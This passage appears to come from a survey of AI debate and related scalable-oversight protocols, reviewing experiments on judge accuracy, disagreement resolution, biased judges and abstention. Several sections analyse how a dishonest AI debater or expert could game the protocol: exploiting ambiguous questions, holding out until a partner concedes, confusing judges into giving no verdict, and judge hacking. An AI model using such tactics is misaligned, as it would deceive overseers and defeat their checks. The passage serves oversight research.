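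Debate beat consultancy across the task types. Beating a judge who answered alone was harder once nothing was hidden.

| Judge | Debate compared with judging alone, text hidden | Debate compared with judging alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

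Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from any protocol, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no capability gap with the debaters. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, and only GPT-3.5 clearly gained. Even that result is weak, because if debate made no difference, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about one time in seven. On the questions with images, the difference between debate and judging alone was also not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

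Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did choosing the best of four drafts. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering tended to lower their accuracy or leave it unchanged. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge who works through the problem alone pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. That seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped judges who checked the critic's claims on code and logic tasks. Both results could hold if judges benefit from testing one specific objection but not from solving the whole problem again, though nobody has tested this directly.

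Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Half were about logic puzzles, which give statements such as "Fae is a cat" and ask what follows. The false answer was a chain of reasoning in which the researchers had swapped "is" and "is not". In 11 of these 12 debates the judge made a logical error, often failing to recognise the flaw even though the honest debater had pointed it out.

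When debaters have no passage to quote, the most promising feature is an objection that the judge can test in a few steps, but some errors can't be tested that way. In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an extra rebuttal during training partly compensated for a weaker judge, though that judge still had a short mathematical solution to read. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines more broadly how far debate can go without a tighter structure.

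### Experts who look for the point in dispute

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., July 2026) proposes a protocol that requires less of the judge. It borrows from human mediation, where a third party helps two people resolve a dispute instead of ruling on it.

1. Two expert models answer a question independently, and the protocol continues only if they disagree.
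2. Each expert reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each states its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. The exchange ends when the experts agree or after five turns. The judge then reads it and answers.

Suppose two models disagree about whether a reaction produces one form of a molecule or a mixture of two mirror-image forms. The answer might depend on whether the reaction happens in one step or two, in which case the experts can resolve the disagreement if they can determine the number of steps.

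The researchers tested the protocol on 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only questions that exactly one of the two experts had answered correctly. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were the judges. Averaged over the four combinations of judge and expert pair, the results were:

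| Accuracy (%) | GPQA | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Judge reads both experts, who don't interact | 56 | 59 | 55 | 57 |
| Debate | 57 | 52 | 38 | 49 |
| Disagreement resolution | 71 | 66 | 49 | 62 |
| Always accepting the stronger expert's answer | 63 | 69 | 62 | 65 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and 8 of these differences were statistically significant. But debate was a weak baseline, averaging only 49.2%. One of the two experts was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. On Humanity's Last Exam, debate scored much lower than that.

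The new protocol's average of 62.1% was also slightly below the 64.6% that a judge would have scored by always accepting the stronger expert's answer. A judge may not know which expert is stronger, but could find out by testing both on a small set of questions with known answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges did better reading the experts' separate arguments than reading either kind of exchange. Jiang and colleagues suggest that on very hard questions, the difficulty of following several turns of discussion may outweigh the benefit.

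The gain over debate came from the experts rather than from better judging. They agreed on the answer to at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy implies that the experts agreed on the wrong answer for more than a third of the questions. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

Their record of when each expert changed its answer shows how this can happen. At each turn, GPT-4o abandoned a right answer about 86% of the time and a wrong one about 87%, so whether it conceded had almost nothing to do with whether its answer was right. Kimi K2 abandoned right answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48%, so its concessions are more informative.

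Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason in good faith, and they consider debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But their figures suggest that a dishonest expert could do particularly well under disagreement resolution, because it would only have to hold its position until a partner like GPT-4o gave in, and the judge would then see two experts agreeing. In a debate the honest side can't concede. This helps little with judges as weak as these, but it matters for better ones. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups.

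Designers could keep the search for a crux but drop the concessions. The debaters would narrow their dispute to one step and then argue opposite sides of it, much as in the debates Barnes and Christiano's team ran at OpenAI. The judge would still need to be able to settle that step.

### Disputed evidence and judges with opinions

When the evidence is mixed, judges often already have an opinion. Michael and colleagues note that their judges had no strong views on the questions, and that debate might work differently on political or ethical issues. Their good results with hidden stories are therefore weak evidence about how debate affects a judge who is already convinced.

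In an experiment on COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues recruited judges from two groups with opposing beliefs. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. In consultancies, an argument that matched a judge's belief often strengthened it whether or not it was true, and judges often resisted arguments against their beliefs. Judges revised their beliefs more selectively after debates. Their final verdicts had a correlation of 0.41 with the truth after debates and 0.20 after consultancies.

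A correlation of 0.41 still leaves many errors. Judges started with the wrong verdict in about 165 of the debates, and the debates corrected a net 31 of those verdicts, or about a fifth. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, some mistaken people also changed their minds, but most did not.

Both experiments used claims whose answers the researchers considered settled. The public may dispute a claim about vaccines even when the evidence clearly favours one side, which gives an honest debater better sources to cite. If specialists disagree, the honest debater may not have this advantage. Debate might then show the judge how strong each case is without reliably identifying the right answer.

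Citations from both sides still help in such disputes, as does an opponent who can point out what a source omits. A panel helps only if most of its members don't share the same mistaken belief.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

Judges can also have a prior belief about the AI itself. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studied people who knew that a model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

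Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 study in which people using a language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had taken fewer turns with the model on average than those who ended up wrong (4.5 compared with 5.6). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, but it doesn't help people detect the model's errors on questions they know nothing about.

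In a preliminary experiment, 192 people used GPT-3.5 to answer difficult two-choice questions. Half also saw the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a one-turn debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who used it without the debate 69%, and people who also read the debate 73%. The last group's accuracy was not significantly different from the model's, so the debate may have helped people avoid doing worse, but it gave them no advantage over accepting all of the model's answers.

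In their main experiment, which did not use debate, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave an initial probability, saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them 74%, no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

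Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One wrote that no information had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as confirmation. Domain experts judged that, on average, only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Finding no contradiction can justify slightly more confidence in an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person believes an answer with 75% confidence, and that research would turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A person who finds none should become about 80% confident, and a person who finds one should drop to 33%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall to about 66%, because the occasional large drops outweigh the small rises. Recchia and colleagues found that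 average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that people gave too much weight to an unsuccessful search.

An opponent that searches for contradictions might correct this, but the study did not test that. It does suggest that judges should not know which answer the model would have given by itself, since knowing this may influence them before the debate starts. Experimenters can hide the model's preference when they assign the two sides, but not in a proposer-critic debate, which opens with the model's own answer. Recchia and colleagues also advise comparing any protocol with simply deferring to the model. They knew of no published test in which human judges overseeing a frontier model had beaten open consultancy.

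### Questions that no fact settles

Some questions in factual tests have no single answer. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found that six came from ambiguous questions. The dishonest debater won these by choosing an interpretation that supported its answer. Researchers usually remove such questions when they notice them. Kenton and colleagues, following Khan and colleagues, left the business ethics questions out of a general-knowledge test because they lacked clearly right and wrong answers.

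Leaving out questions with no evidence the judge can check suits the original purpose of debate. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described the goal as using language models to answer "factual questions no human could otherwise answer". But people also ask AI systems whether to take a job or which policy a city should adopt, and developers have to train models on those questions too.

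A 2025 paper by Carro and colleagues, *AI debaters are more persuasive when arguing in alignment with their own beliefs*, applied debate to subjective questions. Its title is one of its main findings. If so, a debate between two copies of the same model is uneven, because both copies favour the same position but only one defends it.

The term "dishonest debater" also loses its usual meaning here. Neither side has a false answer, so there is no dishonest win rate to measure. A debater can still defend a view it rejects or support its view with false facts.

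Suppose two copies of a model debate whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and the "yes" side wins 70 of 100 debates. The judge may have found the reasons for a ban stronger, or may have favoured a ban from the start. The model may also argue more skilfully for bans because it favours them. Asking for the judge's opinion before the debates would help to identify the judge's bias, and replacing the debaters with a model that opposes bans would help to identify the model's. If "yes" kept winning across judges and models with different leanings, this would show that people with varied views find the case for a ban more convincing. It wouldn't show that a ban is right, because that depends on how much someone values quiet streets compared with easy access.

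Several features can still partly help. Citations and verified quotes guard against false factual premises, such as claims about how much trade shops lost in other cities. Cross-examination can make a debater say whether "ban" includes delivery vans and hold it to that answer. Questions from the judge may matter more than they did in the reading tests, because only the judge or user knows which priorities should decide the matter. A panel's split vote is also informative, since a vote of five to two in favour of a ban reflects a disagreement rather than two errors by the minority.

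### Scoring debates without an answer key

Researchers can't calculate accuracy without known answers, and every available substitute measure can make a protocol look better than it is.

The most familiar way to test a protocol on these questions is to count how often its verdicts match those of an expert panel, which can study each question for longer than the judge can. Many ordinary answer keys also come from experts, such as those who wrote and validated the GPQA questions. But experts can be wrong too. Suppose a protocol agrees with a panel on 85% of two-choice questions and the panel is wrong on 10%. The protocol's true accuracy could be anywhere from 75%, if it repeats all the panel's mistakes, to 95%, if it avoids them all. It may well repeat them, because language models learn partly from what experts have written. On subjective questions, agreement with experts measures only whether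 the judge shares their values.

For a question about the future, researchers can record the judge's verdict and wait for the outcome. Arguments in a debate can't change whether a bridge needs repairs within two years, for example. But waiting is slow, and researchers need many outcomes to compare protocols. To have an 80% chance of telling a protocol that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, they would need about 360 questions for each, if they used different questions for the two. Questions that resolve quickly may also differ from the ones that matter most. Some questions never resolve, such as what would have happened if a city had not banned cars.

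Researchers can check whether verdicts are consistent without knowing the right answer. They rerun the debate with new speeches, a different speaking order or other judges, and see whether the same side wins. They can also reverse the question, since a judge who favours banning cars should not also favour keeping them. Inconsistent verdicts are a clear warning. Consistent verdicts are only weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge who always prefers the longer speech, or who shares a common false belief, will give the same wrong verdict every time. Debaters trained for consistency could learn to exploit these errors.

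These checks cover some of each other's weaknesses when used together. For instance, researchers could use consistency to find unstable verdicts with little effort, then send experts only the questions with stable verdicts. None of the three checks would reliably detect judge hacking during training, which Kenton and colleagues tracked in 2026 with the help of known answers.

### Letting the judge return no verdict

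A judge who has to pick a side will sometimes have to guess. Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions the best strategy for both debaters may be to make arguments too complex for the judge to follow, leading to a stalemate. In his research agenda, Bowman prefers reliable answers to some questions over answers to all of them.

How confident a judge should be before deciding depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong verdict does c times as much harm as a right one does good, and no verdict counts as zero, the judge should decide only when the probability of being right, p, satisfies:

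p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 75% for c = 3 and 95% for c = 19. When Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold from 60% to 75% in their two-turn debates, wrong final verdicts fell by 7.4 points and right ones by 7.5. So the judges mostly gave up verdicts that were about as accurate as a coin toss, which is roughly what such a rule should achieve.

Letting judges decline to answer below a confidence threshold depends on their knowing when they are unsure. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, and more accurate at every confidence threshold tested. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' study grew more confident in wrong answers, so a threshold could have let those answers through. Researchers should report the share of questions a judge answers along with the judge's accuracy on them, because a judge can look very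 accurate by deciding only the easy cases.

Debaters may also exploit the judge's option to give no verdict. If a debater with a weak case has a 20% chance of winning by arguing, and no verdict counts as half a win, it does better by confusing the judge into giving no verdict. If both debaters instead get nothing when there is no verdict, that debater has a reason to argue properly, but an honest debater loses its reward whenever its opponent confuses the judge.

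A judge who declines to rule should say why, because the next step depends on the reason. If the judge couldn't follow the argument, the question can go to a stronger judge. If the evidence was balanced, that may call for another search or for waiting. If the question depends on values, more debate won't settle it, but the debate can still give the person who has to decide a list of considerations to weigh that both sides accepted.
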